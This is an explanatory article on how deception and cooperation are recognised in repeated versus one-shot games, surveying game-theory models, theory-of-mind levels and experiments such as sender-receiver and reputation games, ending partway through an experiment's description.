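# Recognising deception and cooperation in repeated games between theory-of-mind agents, compared with one-shot games

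## What are repeated games, theory-of-mind agents and deception?

In a repeated game, the same players play several rounds and can act on what happened in earlier ones. A one-shot game has a single round. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and intentions to others and to reason about them. A player with this ability can try to work out whether a partner intends to cooperate or deceive, and can also use it to deceive the partner. Game theorists, cognitive scientists and computer scientists study both uses with mathematical models, simulated agents, human volunteers and, more recently, language models.

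In the prisoner's dilemma, the most familiar game in the field, two players, Ann and Bob, can each cooperate or defect, which means taking the selfish action at the other's expense. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points. If both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In this example, each first promises to cooperate, and then both choose at the same moment.

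If Ann and Bob play only once, Ann learns very little from Bob's promise, because defecting gives him a higher payoff whether she cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). He would make the same promise whether or not he meant to cheat. If he does cheat, Ann finds out only when she sees her payoff of 0, after the game has ended.

If Ann and Bob play ten times instead, by round four Ann can compare three promises with three actions, which she could not do in a single game. Bob knows this. If he breaks his promise in round two, he gains 2 extra points, but Ann may refuse to cooperate again, and eight rounds at 1 point instead of 3 would lose him 16. So he has a reason to protect his reputation, meaning what others believe about him given his past conduct. He can also exploit that reputation. After nine kept promises Ann may have stopped guarding against him, and he loses least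 by breaking the tenth because no rounds follow. Repetition therefore gives an observer more behaviour to judge, but it also gives the player being observed a motive to stage that behaviour.

### Histories, horizons and the weight of the future

*Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring* (Manea, 2016) gives the standard formal version. The stage game is the game that players face in each round. The history at a given date is the list of all actions up to then, along with any messages if players can also talk. A strategy assigns a choice, or a set of probabilities over choices, to every possible history. Each round between Ann and Bob can end in four ways, so 4⁹, or 262,144, different histories could precede round ten, and a complete strategy must cover each one. In the one-shot game the only history is the empty one, so a strategy cannot include threats or rewards that depend on earlier play.

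Players usually care less about later rounds than about earlier ones. A discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, expresses how much less: a point one round away is worth δ points now, a point two rounds away δ². With payoffs u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on, the value of an endless game is

U = (1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

where the factor 1 − δ keeps the total on the same scale as a single round. Let Ann follow a harsh rule: cooperate until Bob defects once, then defect for ever. If Bob always cooperates, U is 3. If he defects at once and for ever, he gets 5 in the first round and 1 in all the others, which comes to 5 − 4δ. The two are equal at δ = 1/2. Above that value the future weighs enough to keep a selfish Bob honest, and below it the same threat fails. One can also read δ as the chance that there will be another round at all.

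If two selfish players know that round ten is the last, both defect in it, as they would in a one-shot game, because they have no future cooperation to protect. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument starts from a known last round, so it doesn't apply if nobody knows which round is the last.

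People don't follow this logic all the way. *Cooperation, Deception and Theory of Mind in a Cyclic Game* (Top, de Weerd and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments in which participants who knew the end point mostly cooperated until the later rounds. This isn't necessarily a failure of reasoning, because the backward argument depends on each player being sure that the other is selfish, and in most encounters neither player is.

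### Promises, types and evidence

Ann's and Bob's promises are cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and do not directly change the payoffs. Cheap talk can work in a single round if the players' interests coincide. For example, two friends who want to meet and don't mind where gain by telling each other the truth about where they will go. When interests clash, as in the prisoner's dilemma, a one-shot promise carries no information between selfish players. Promises become more useful over several rounds because Ann can compare what Bob said with what he did.

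Ann learns about Bob's type, the hidden facts that drive his choices. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, take the term from game theory, where it covers all of a player's private information that bears on its decisions. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, split the type into the agent's beliefs and its persona, which includes what it values. In their model, the persona stays fixed while the beliefs change during play. Bob may be just as opportunistic in round eight as in round one but behave differently because his beliefs about Ann have changed.

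Bayes' rule tells Ann how to revise her opinion. For any type and any action she observes,

P(type | action) = P(action | type) × P(type) ÷ P(action)

Suppose Bob is either reliable, and keeps nine promises in ten, or an opportunist, who keeps six in ten. Ann initially considers the two equally likely. After Bob keeps his first promise, her probability that he is reliable rises to 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5), which is 0.6. After five kept promises in a row, it is about 0.88. If he then breaks one, it drops to 0.65, which is between its values after the first and second kept promises. One broken promise cancels the effect of more than three kept ones because opportunists break promises four times as often as reliable partners do, but keep them only a third less often.

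Ann's calculation is reliable only if the percentages are correct. An opportunist who keeps nine promises in ten until the final round looks exactly like a reliable partner until then. Acting as a different type would act, so that the observer draws the wrong conclusion, is called a masquerade. If Ann knows that opportunists behave this way, no number of kept promises changes her estimate. If she still believes that they keep only six promises in ten, each kept promise makes her more confident that the opportunist is reliable. To do better, she needs some idea of what Bob thinks she is looking for.

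### Levels of theory of mind

Game theory's usual method, equilibrium analysis, often assumes that players can nest such thoughts without limit (I know that you know that I know, and so on). Theory-of-mind models limit this nesting. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) simulated such agents, at levels labelled ToM₀, ToM₁ and ToM₂, playing rock-paper-scissors repeatedly against the same opponent. Suppose that Ann and Bob have both mostly played paper so far, and consider Ann at each level in turn.

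As a ToM₀ agent, Ann predicts Bob's next move from her memory of his past moves. He has mostly played paper, so she expects paper and plays scissors. She has no notion that Bob wants anything.

As a ToM₁ agent, she puts herself in Bob's place. He has watched her play paper, so she predicts that he will expect paper and answer with scissors, and she plays rock.

As a ToM₂ agent, she considers that Bob may be doing the same to her. If so, he would expect her to respond to his earlier papers with scissors and would play rock, so she plays paper.

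Ann's best move depends on how Bob is reasoning, which she can't see. The simulated ToM₁ agent therefore tracks its confidence in its first-order prediction as a number between 0 and 1, and uses that number to weigh the prediction against what simple memory suggests. If Bob plays rock no matter what she does, Ann can go back to reasoning as a ToM₀ agent, but she needs several rounds to find this out. In a one-shot game, she has no earlier rounds against which to check her theory of Bob, and a ToM₀ agent has nothing to remember.

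Research groups start counting levels of theory of mind at different points. De Weerd and Verbrugge's group in Groningen starts at ToM-0, and Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd (2026), in *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, still describe a ToM-0 reasoner as one who can reason only about observable behaviour and facts about the world. The interactive decision models of Alon and colleagues use "depth of mentalising" (DoM) and start one level lower, at DoM(−1). A DoM(−1) agent treats the other player's actions as features of its surroundings. A DoM(0) agent assumes that it faces a DoM(−1) agent and infers from the actions what that agent wants. Wants are unobservable, so DoM(0) goes beyond the Groningen ToM-0, but it isn't quite ToM-1 because the partner it imagines has no beliefs about it.

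Level 0 means different things in different papers. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, use ToM(0) for an agent that infers preferences, which is a different reasoner from the Groningen agent with the same label. *Multi-Round Trust Game Quantifies Inter-Individual Differences in Social Exchange* has a level-0 investor who likewise models how much a partner dislikes unequal outcomes. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, whose framework underlies the DoM models, define a simpler level 0 that treats the other player's actions as noise. In the level-k theory of economics, which *Eye Movements in Strategic Choice* describes, the simplest level-0 player picks at random.

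| Label | Where | What the agent represents about its partner |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | Level-k theory | Nothing; in the simplest version it chooses at random |
| Level 0 | Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi | Nothing separate; the partner's actions are noise |
| DoM(−1) | Alon and colleagues | Nothing separate; it reacts to the partner's actions |
| ToM₀ or ToM-0 | de Weerd and colleagues | What the partner tends to do |
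| DoM(0) | Alon and colleagues | What the partner wants |
| ToM₁ or ToM-1 | de Weerd and colleagues | That the partner wants to win and has expectations about the agent's moves |
| DoM(1) | Alon and colleagues | What the partner wants, and what it believes the agent wants |

These differences matter most when the game repeats. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out that an agent that treats its partner as noise can't revise its model of that partner, however long they play. Over the same rounds, a ToM₀ agent learns the partner's habits and a DoM(0) agent learns the partner's goals. Figures for human reasoning depth also need careful comparison. Top and colleagues report that adults usually manage first-order or at most second-order reasoning, while Alon and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.6 levels on average. That estimate comes from the economists' tradition, so it shouldn't be read as 1.6 on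 the DoM scale. It is safer to keep each paper's own numbers and check what a level-zero agent can do in that paper.

### False announcements, deceptions and defections

If Bob promises to cooperate, wants Ann to believe him and then defects, he has sent a false message, given Ann a false belief and acted selfishly. Because these three things often occur together, it is easy to measure one and report another, but they can also occur separately.

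A false announcement is a message that does not match the state of the world or the sender's later action, whether or not anyone believes it. If Bob sincerely announces that he will defect, but then changes his mind and cooperates, his announcement is false but involves neither intentional deception nor defection.

A player can defect without deceiving anyone. For example, Bob can tell Ann that he is going to defect and then do it. Ann loses out, but she knew beforehand that she would.

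Deception means deliberately causing a false belief in another player for one's own ends, which is close to the wording Alon and colleagues use. It does not require a message, a cooperative arrangement to defect from, or repeated encounters. The 2023 simulations by Alon and colleagues illustrate this with a single encounter, in which a buyer picks one of two fruits while a seller watches, and the seller then sets prices for a later sale. A buyer who prefers oranges but has an apple close at hand takes the apple. The seller concludes that the buyer likes apples and lowers the price of the orange.

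Lying is narrower than deception. Top and colleagues define it as uttering a sentence one believes to be false, intending someone else to believe it. Taken literally, this definition means a misinformed liar can accidentally tell the truth. It also makes lying depend on intention, which experimenters can't observe directly and which repetition makes harder to infer. In their 2025 experiment, pairs of players met for twenty rounds, and in each round one player signalled which number they were about to choose. Top and colleagues note that after several false signals, both players may assume the signal means nothing. A later false signal may then no longer be an attempt to deceive.

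### Recognising a move in time

Ann can recognise Bob's intentions before or after she moves. If she realises before her move in round six that his promise is false, she defects too and earns 1 point instead of 0. If she realises only after that round, she still gets 0 for it, but she can defect in the remaining four rounds. If Bob keeps defecting, this earns her 4 points more than cooperating would. If she finds out after round ten, the discovery is of practical use only if Bob has another partner whom she can warn.

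People usually seem to recognise deception late. Top and colleagues cite research in which people seldom beat chance at detecting it. Their later paper describes truth-default theory, which holds that people assume honesty until something makes them suspicious, and uncover most lies after the fact, through a confession or new evidence. If that is right, a one-shot game puts victims at a disadvantage, because the evidence tends to arrive after their last move. The fruit seller, for example, has already set its prices when it sees the buyer come back for the orange. A suspicious seller might then guess why the buyer chose the apple first, but it would be too late to change the prices.

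## How much can a single round reveal?

Before she moves in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, Ann knows the payoffs, so she can work out what Bob would gain by cheating her. She also has a prior, meaning her opinion of how common different types of partner are. Finally, she has Bob's promise and, if they meet in person, his face, voice and phrasing. Bob's action would usually be better evidence than any of these, but she sees it only after her own move. How much she could learn from it still matters, because any longer history consists of such actions.

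### Inferring goals from one action

Planning leads from goals and beliefs to actions. An observer who sees only the action can run the same reasoning backwards, which cognitive scientists call inverse planning. Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, give the example of a woman walking towards the office kitchen with a mug in her hand. She probably wants coffee and believes that there is some, and an observer can infer this even if he knows that the coffee has just run out. The general formula is

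P(M | A, E) ∝ P(A | M, E) × P(M | E)

where M is a possible state of mind (a set of goals and beliefs), A is the observed action and E is the environment. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer works out the right-hand side for every candidate M, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

This is Bayes' rule again, with one addition. In the earlier example Ann simply assumed that reliable partners keep nine promises in ten. With inverse planning she derives such figures from the assumption that people tend to do what serves their goals. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, use a standard version of that assumption:

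P(a | M) ∝ exp(λ × EU(a))

EU(a) is the expected utility of action a, or how good a player with state of mind M expects the outcome to be on average. The number λ sets how closely the player's choices follow expected utility. At λ = 0 the player picks at random, and at high values the player nearly always picks the action with the higher expected utility.

Suppose Bob has promised to cooperate and thinks there is an 80% chance that Ann will keep her own promise. Ann considers three kinds of partner equally likely and sets λ to 1 for the first two.

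An egoist cares only about his own points. Cooperating gives him 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 on average, and defecting gives him 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. With these averages, the formula gives a 14% chance that he cooperates.

A reciprocator dislikes cheating someone who cooperates as much as losing 4 points, so the 5 points from exploiting Ann are worth only 1 to him. This gives defecting an expected utility of 1, compared with 2.4 for cooperating, and he cooperates 80% of the time.

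A random partner has a λ of 0 and cooperates half the time.

| Partner | Chance of cooperating | Ann's prior | If Bob cooperates | If Bob defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 80% | 33% | 56% | 13% |
| Egoist | 14% | 33% | 10% | 55% |
| Random | 50% | 33% | 35% | 32% |

If Bob cooperates, "reciprocator" becomes Ann's best guess, but it still has a 44% chance of being wrong. He is about as likely to be a random partner as before. Her uncertainty about his type, measured as entropy, falls from 1.58 bits to 1.33, a reduction of only about a sixth.

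The calculation leaves out the partner's promise because all three kinds of partner would make it. If a random partner promised only half the time, a promise would make it less likely that Ann's partner was random, but it still wouldn't help her tell a reciprocator from an egoist.

Ann's inference depends heavily on her prior. If she had started out believing that 80% of people are egoists and 10% belong to each of the other types, egoist would remain the most likely type (46%) even after Bob cooperated. Her inference also depends on Bob's opinion of her. A reciprocator who gives Ann only a 20% chance of keeping her promise will defect 60% of the time. A single defection may therefore come from greed or from distrust, and Ann cannot tell which without knowing what Bob expected.

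Observers readily infer a player's motives from a single choice. Houlihan and colleagues made up scenarios based on the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants talk and then secretly choose to split a jackpot or steal it. If both split, they share the money. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Online participants saw one player's choice and rated what the player wanted and expected. They inferred that a player who split cared less about money, and was more averse to ending up ahead of the other contestant, than one who stole. They also inferred that players who split wanted the audience to see them as unselfish, while players who stole wanted to be seen as strong competitors. The inverse-planning model made very similar inferences. However, the study measured only whether the model agreed with the observers, so both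 could have been wrong about real contestants.

### True messages and deceptive intentions

In a sender-receiver game, one player knows something and sends a message about it, and the other then takes an action that determines both payoffs. In *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions*, Volz, Vogeley and colleagues (2015) had 34 volunteers play as senders in a brain scanner. On each trial, the sender saw what both players would earn from two options, blue and red, and told the receiver which one would supposedly earn them more. The receiver, who saw only the message, picked a colour. The sender also had to predict which colour the receiver would pick.

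The players' interests conflicted in 45 of the 90 payoff tables. In 27, the sender earned the same either way, and in the other 18, the same colour was better for both players. Senders never learned what the receiver chose. Receivers saw only their own payoff from the colour they had picked, so they could not check whether a message was true. This limited feedback made the 90 trials close to 90 one-shot games, though each sender faced the same receiver throughout. Some senders still said afterwards that they had considered the order of their earlier blue and red messages.

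Senders lied in 61% of conflict trials and in about 25% of trials of each of the other two kinds. They lied more when they had more to gain and less when the receiver had more to lose. Across all trials, 57% of messages were true, so a receiver who believed every message would have picked the better colour only slightly more often than by chance. A receiver who knew which group a table belonged to could have done better by following the message when interests were aligned and picking the other colour when they conflicted.

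Checking only whether messages were true would have missed much of the apparent deception. In 59% of the conflict trials in which senders told the truth, they expected the receiver not to follow the message. Volz and colleagues use the term "sophisticated deception" for telling the truth in the hope that the receiver will take it for a lie. Counting these cases raised the overall rate of deception from 43% to 66%.

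That higher figure probably includes some senders who were only pessimistic about being believed. When interests were aligned, senders also expected disbelief after 32% of their true messages, although disbelief would have cost them money, so they were very unlikely to be deceiving the receiver for their own gain. Asking senders what they expect brings an experimenter closer to their intentions, but senders may expect disbelief without wanting it.

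The scans and response times give some independent support for the distinction. Senders took about 0.16 seconds longer over either kind of deception than over plain truth, and both kinds came with more activity in the right temporoparietal junction, a brain region associated with reasoning about other minds. Zheltyakova, Kireev and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *Neural mechanisms of deception in a social context* and found the same differences for both kinds. Receivers in these games did not have access to the response times or the scans.

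### More honesty and more trust than theory predicts

Game theory makes a sharp prediction about one-shot messages: the further apart the players' interests are, the less a message can convey. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested this with students in Los Angeles. The sender saw a secret number s, which was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and sent a message about it. The receiver then chose an action a from 1 to 9. Their payoffs were

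receiver: 110 − 10 × |s − a|^1.4

sender: 110 − 10 × |s + d − a|^1.4

The receiver did best by matching the secret number, while the sender wanted the receiver to choose a number d higher. If d was 4 and the secret number was 3, for example, the sender wanted the receiver to choose 7. If receivers believed messages, senders would exaggerate. Receivers who foresaw this would discount what they heard, and senders would exaggerate further. In the only equilibrium at d = 4 (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing theirs alone), messages carry no information and the receiver always chooses 5.

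Cai and Wang measured information by correlation, where 0 means two numbers are unrelated and 1 means they move together perfectly. The predictions below are for the most informative equilibrium.

| d | Secret number and message: predicted | Actual | Message and action: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
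| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

As the theory predicts, both correlations fell as interests diverged. But senders revealed more than it predicts, and receivers relied on messages more, except at d = 0.5, where the theory already predicts complete honesty. At d = 4, the secret number averaged 3.25 when a sender reported 5, so the message was an exaggeration but still contained information.

Trusting senders lowered receivers' earnings at d = 4, where they averaged 65.8 points but could have expected 71.6 by ignoring every message and choosing 5. Senders averaged 36.9, more than the predicted 29.5. Two players met at most once, so partners could not reward or punish each other later. Both saw the full outcome after each round and could learn how people in general behaved, but Cai and Wang found no clear learning over 31 rounds. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar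 excess honesty among Taiwanese players.

One explanation is that people differ in how many steps ahead they reason. Cai and Wang start from a sender who tells the truth and a receiver who believes the message. One step up, the sender names the action he wants, and the receiver who anticipates this subtracts d from the message. Cai and Wang could assign about 75% of participants to these types, and the mixture of types, with some random error, reproduced the results well. Their simplest sender is honest, unlike the usual level-0 player in level-k theory, who chooses at random. A sender who picks messages at random is following the uninformative equilibrium, so a model that started with random senders could not explain the excess honesty.

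### Lies that suit the listener

Cai and Wang's receivers could discount a message, but they could not accuse the sender of lying. *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2022) added that option. In its game, the sender draws ten marbles from a box of red and blue ones and reports how many are red. If the receiver accepts a report of r red marbles, the sender gets r points and the receiver gets 10 − r, whether or not the report is true. If the receiver rejects a lie, the receiver gains 5 points and the sender loses 5. Rejecting a true report gives the same payoffs as accepting it, minus a 5-point penalty for the receiver.

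If the receiver accepts a report of seven, they end up 4 points behind the sender. If they reject it, they end up 10 points ahead if it is a lie and 9 points behind if it is true. The experimenters told players to win by the largest margin they could, so rejecting makes sense once the probability of a lie exceeds 5/19, or 26%. For a report of three, the threshold is 45%. The receiver therefore needs less evidence of a lie to reject a report that favours the sender more.

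To estimate the probability of a lie, the receiver must consider how likely the report is to be true and what the sender would say in each case. If 80% of the marbles in the box are red, a draw of exactly seven red ones happens about one time in five. If 20% are red, it happens less than once in a thousand draws. Oey and colleagues therefore model the two players together:

Value of rejecting r = Σₖ U_R(reject, r, k) × P_S(r | k) × P(k)

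Value of reporting r = Σ_c U_S(r, c, k) × P_R(c | r)

Here k is the true number of red marbles, c is the receiver's choice to accept or reject, and U_R and U_S are the two players' payoffs. The receiver needs P_S, a model of how the sender reports, and the sender needs P_R, a model of how the receiver responds. Each model contains the other, and in a contest this reasoning can cycle without settling. Oey and colleagues avoid this by having each player assume a mixture of opponents who reason to different depths.

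In the first experiment by Oey and colleagues, 212 students each played 100 rounds, alternating between the two roles. They believed they were playing a person, but the opponent was a computer. Their only feedback was the running scores after every fifth round, and they hardly improved over time. When senders earned points for red and had drawn five red marbles, their false reports averaged 4.8 if 20% of the marbles in the box were red, 5.5 if half were and 6.3 if 80% were. The researchers counted every false number as a lie, so some of these reports may have been mistakes. Receivers also took the sender's interests into account. With an evenly mixed box, they were most willing to accept a report of about 3.6 red marbles when senders earned points for red, and about 6.6 when senders earned points for blue.

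These senders might have reported numbers that seemed plausible to themselves. In a second experiment, with 258 students, receivers saw only part of the box through a window, while senders saw the whole box and knew what the receiver could see. Senders fitted their lies mainly to the receiver's view, which accounted for about 12% of the variation in false reports, compared with 0.3% for the true contents of the box. They also lied more often when the marbles the receiver could see made a high number easier to believe. This is good evidence that people use theory of mind to design a lie even when they have no history with the listener.

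### Judging strangers

Most research on lie detection has looked at how people speak and behave. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges who had no special training or aids. On average, judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths, so they tended to believe what they heard. If half of all statements are lies, such a judge calling a statement a lie raises the probability that it is one from 50% to only about 55%. Ann learns far more from Bob's single action in the worked example.

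Oey and colleagues argue that this research paid too little attention to what liars say and what listeners already know. Receivers in their study used both the content of a report and the sender's incentives, so the poor average accuracy at detecting lies may not hold when these cues are informative. But the opponent was a computer with no face or voice, and the study did not test how well people spot a human liar.

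People have had more mixed results when predicting whether a stranger will cooperate. Sylwester, Lyons and colleagues (2012), in *The role of Theory of Mind in assessing cooperative intentions*, asked 88 people to judge 40 contestants from *Golden Balls*. Half saw clips of a minute or two in which the contestants tried to persuade each other, and they judged an average of 19.8 of the 40 correctly, no better than guessing. The other half saw only the few seconds before the choices were revealed and averaged 21.0, slightly above chance. Viewers of the long clips recognised 41% of the defectors, compared with 54% for viewers of the short ones. The speeches may have helped defectors hide their intentions.

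Participants also took a theory-of-mind test in which they matched photographs of eyes to emotions. Among those who watched the long clips, higher scorers recognised more of the cooperators but fewer of the defectors, which suggests they were more trusting rather than better judges. In a second study, 99 students judged photographs of people taken at the moment they revealed their choice in a prisoner's dilemma. The students did no better than chance, and neither the eyes test nor a test of reasoning about beliefs predicted their accuracy.

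Sylwester and colleagues add that in 44% of 281 episodes of the show, one contestant split and the other stole. They take this as evidence that the cooperators misread their partners. Some surely did, but a contestant who expects the other to steal loses no money by splitting, because they will go home with nothing either way.

People may predict a player's choice better after talking to the player than after seeing a clip or photograph. In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three new studies and reanalysed all the replications they knew of. They concluded that people can predict each other's choices in a prisoner's dilemma after a brief interaction, even though each has an incentive to deceive the other. Conversation may bring out cues that a clip or photograph does not, or it may let people influence each other's choices, which would make those choices easier to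 predict.

### What one observation leaves open

When Bob cooperated in the worked example, Ann still had to allow a 35% chance that he had chosen at random. If his chances of cooperating stayed the same in every round, that chance would fall to about 20% after he cooperated three times in a row, and to less than 1% after ten.

Those figures assume that Bob is not pretending to be another type. Suppose instead that an egoist who expects ten rounds is as likely as a reciprocator to cooperate in round one. If Ann allows for this and sees Bob cooperate, she should assign a probability of 38% to each of these two types. In the one-shot game, the same action cut the egoist's probability from 33% to 10%.

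## How does a record of honesty make a later lie work?

An egoist who cooperates in round one to pass for a reciprocator gives up points now in the hope of gaining more later. Senders of messages face the same trade-off. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a receiver who must decide whether to trust a sender with uncertain motives. The sender may be a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Since promises are cheap talk, a sender becomes credible only by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information.

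An enemy has a reason to tell the truth, because each accurate message makes the receiver more likely to act on the next one, even though it also helps the receiver, which the enemy dislikes. At some point the enemy may do better by exploiting this trust with a lie. Once the receiver discovers the lie, the enemy loses its credibility, so lying is worthwhile only if the immediate gain exceeds whatever the enemy could still gain from a clean record. The enemy is therefore most tempted to lie when a message concerns something important, or when few rounds remain.

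Ettinger and Jehiel (2020), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, give two examples. During the Second World War, the Germans took control of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and kept up its radio transmissions to Moscow. At first they included accurate and important information, presumably to preserve Moscow's trust until a false report could do the most damage. The other example is a waiter named Vincent, who served large parties. When the first customer chose a starter, Vincent would say that it wasn't very good that evening and suggest a cheaper one. Because this advice seemed to cost him money, the table trusted him when he then recommended the most expensive wine.

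### When good conduct reveals nothing

Salonen and Wiberg give a political example with five rounds in *Reputation Pays* (1987). In each round a board fills a post, such as the chair of a trade union. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board. A more effective candidate is worth 1 if he follows the policy the board likes and 0 if he doesn't. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he shares its preference. In a one-shot game the more effective candidate is worth only 1/3 on average, so the board picks the safe one.

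Over five rounds, even a candidate who prefers a different policy has a reason to follow the board's. He earns 3 in a round if he holds the post and pursues his own policy, 2 if he holds it and follows the board's, and 1 if he pursues his own policy without the post. Salonen and Wiberg describe an equilibrium in which the board appoints him and he follows its policy for three rounds, whichever policy he prefers. In round four, a candidate who disagrees with the board switches to his own policy with probability one half, and in round five he switches for certain.

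Both types of candidate behave the same way for the first three rounds, so the board's estimate of the probability that the candidate shares its preference stays at 1/3. It rises to 1/2 only if the candidate behaves well in round four. The board still benefits from the pretence, because it gets 1 instead of 0.5 in each of the first three rounds. If it knew that the candidate disagreed with it, it would choose the safe option every time and both would be worse off.

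This arrangement works because the candidate values the post even while he behaves well. An enemy in Sobel's sense gains only the chance to mislead from being trusted, so he has less reason to stay honest for long.

### A game with one important round

Ettinger and Jehiel based their experiment on Sobel's model. A sender and a receiver play 20 rounds together. In each round a computer picks a state, s, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The sender sees the state and reports 0 or 1. The receiver then chooses any number a between 0 and 1, and afterwards learns the true state. Their payoffs in points are

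receiver: 100w × (1 − (a − s)²)

opposed sender: 100w × (a − s)²

The weight w is 5 in round five and 1 in every other round. With probability α = 0.2, the sender is a machine that always tells the truth. Otherwise the sender is a person who earns exactly what the receiver loses. The receiver doesn't know which type he faces.

The distance d between the report and the receiver's number measures his distrust. At d = 0 he believes the report completely, at 0.5 he ignores it, and at 1 he assumes the opposite is true. With these payoffs, he does best in any single round by setting d equal to the probability that the report is false.

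Suppose first that there is only one round, with a weight of 1. The opposed sender earns 100(1 − d)² if she lies and 100d² if she tells the truth, so lying earns her an extra

100 × (1 − 2d)

If d were below 0.5, the opposed sender would always lie. Then 80% of reports would be false, and the receiver would want to raise d to 0.8. If d were above 0.5, she would always tell the truth, and he would want to lower d to 0. The only stable value is 0.5, where she has no preference between lying and telling the truth. For the receiver to choose 0.5, half of all reports must be false. Since only 80% of senders can lie, the opposed sender must lie with probability 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625. The receiver gets no benefit from the honest machines, because opposed senders lie just often enough to cancel out the information in the machines' reports.

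In the 20-round game, a single lie reveals that the sender is a person, since a machine never lies. From then on the receiver ignores her reports, and she earns 25 points in an ordinary round or 125 in round five. If she lies early, she cannot exploit a record of honesty later, so she will lie in round one only if it earns her extra points immediately, which requires d to be below 0.5.

Ettinger and Jehiel calculate the game's only sequential equilibrium, in which each player makes the best choice at every point given their beliefs, and those beliefs fit the other player's strategy. In round one the opposed sender lies with probability 0.482, compared with 0.625 in the one-round game. The rational receiver's distrust is 0.8 × 0.482, or 0.386, so he gives the first report some weight and trusts it more than he would in the one-round game.

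In this equilibrium, an opposed sender who has told the truth four times always lies in round five. The deceptive tactic is to tell the truth in the low-stakes rounds and lie in the round with the highest stakes, and she uses it with a probability of about 14%. A receiver who has seen four true reports thinks there is a 65% chance that the sender is a machine, and sets d at 0.354.

A record of honesty therefore helps a liar even against a receiver who fully understands the tactic. Her lie in round five earns 209 points, compared with 125 if he ignored her, but her four true reports earn only 29 points in total, compared with 100 if he ignored them. Over the five rounds she makes 238 points, only 13 more than if he ignored her throughout. She would also make about 238 by first lying in any earlier round, so she is willing to choose between these plans at random.

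### Naive and sophisticated receivers

Ettinger and Jehiel told receivers that human senders lied in half of their reports on average. A naive receiver takes this to mean that people lie half the time in every round, whatever has happened before. If he has seen no lie before round k, his distrust in that round is

d_k = (1 − α)(1/2)^k ÷ (α + (1 − α)(1/2)^(k−1))

The denominator is the probability that every report so far has been true, whether the sender is a machine or a person who happened to tell the truth each time. The numerator is the probability that the sender is a person who has told the truth so far and now lies. With α = 0.2, the fraction is 0.4 ÷ 1 = 0.40 in round one, 0.2 ÷ 0.6 = 0.33 in round two, and 0.025 ÷ 0.25 = 0.10 in round five.

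| Round | Weight | Distrust in the sequential equilibrium | Naive receiver's distrust | Sophisticated receiver's distrust | Sender's points for a lie to a naive receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 36 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 44 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 56 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 69 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 405 |

The naive receiver is least suspicious in the round where a lie earns the sender the most points. He applies Bayes' rule correctly, and after four true reports he is 80% sure that the sender is a machine. His mistake is to consider how often people lie without considering when they would want to, much as Ann assumed that opportunists keep six promises in ten in every round. Against him, the deceptive tactic earns 441 points over five rounds, compared with 236 for a sender who lies in round one.

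A sophisticated receiver considers when a sender would want to lie. Ettinger and Jehiel model a population in which a quarter of human senders and a quarter of receivers are sophisticated, and the rest are naive. Naive senders don't realise that their reports affect how much the receiver will trust them later, so they lie at random, half the time. Sophisticated senders use the deceptive tactic.

Of 100 senders in this population, 20 are machines, 20 are sophisticated people and 60 are naive people. All the machines and sophisticated senders tell the truth for four rounds, and so do about 4 naive senders, by chance. That leaves about 44 senders with clean records. In round five, the 20 sophisticated senders lie, along with about 2 of those 4 naive senders. Half of the reports from senders with clean records are then false, so the sophisticated receiver raises his distrust from 0.17 to 0.50.

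In the first four rounds, the sophisticated receiver deliberately copies the naive one. He knows that sophisticated senders are still telling the truth, so he could earn slightly more by trusting reports further. But this would reveal his type to them, and he gains more by catching them off guard in round five. When he is paired with a sophisticated sender, both players are therefore hiding their types.

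### How often people used the tactic

Ettinger and Jehiel ran the experiment and its variants in Paris with 417 participants, mostly students. In each session of the main version, eight people and two machines acted as senders for ten receivers. They played the 20-round game five times, paired at random each time. Receivers knew that a fifth of senders were honest machines and that the others lied half the time. They did not know that human senders profited from misleading them.

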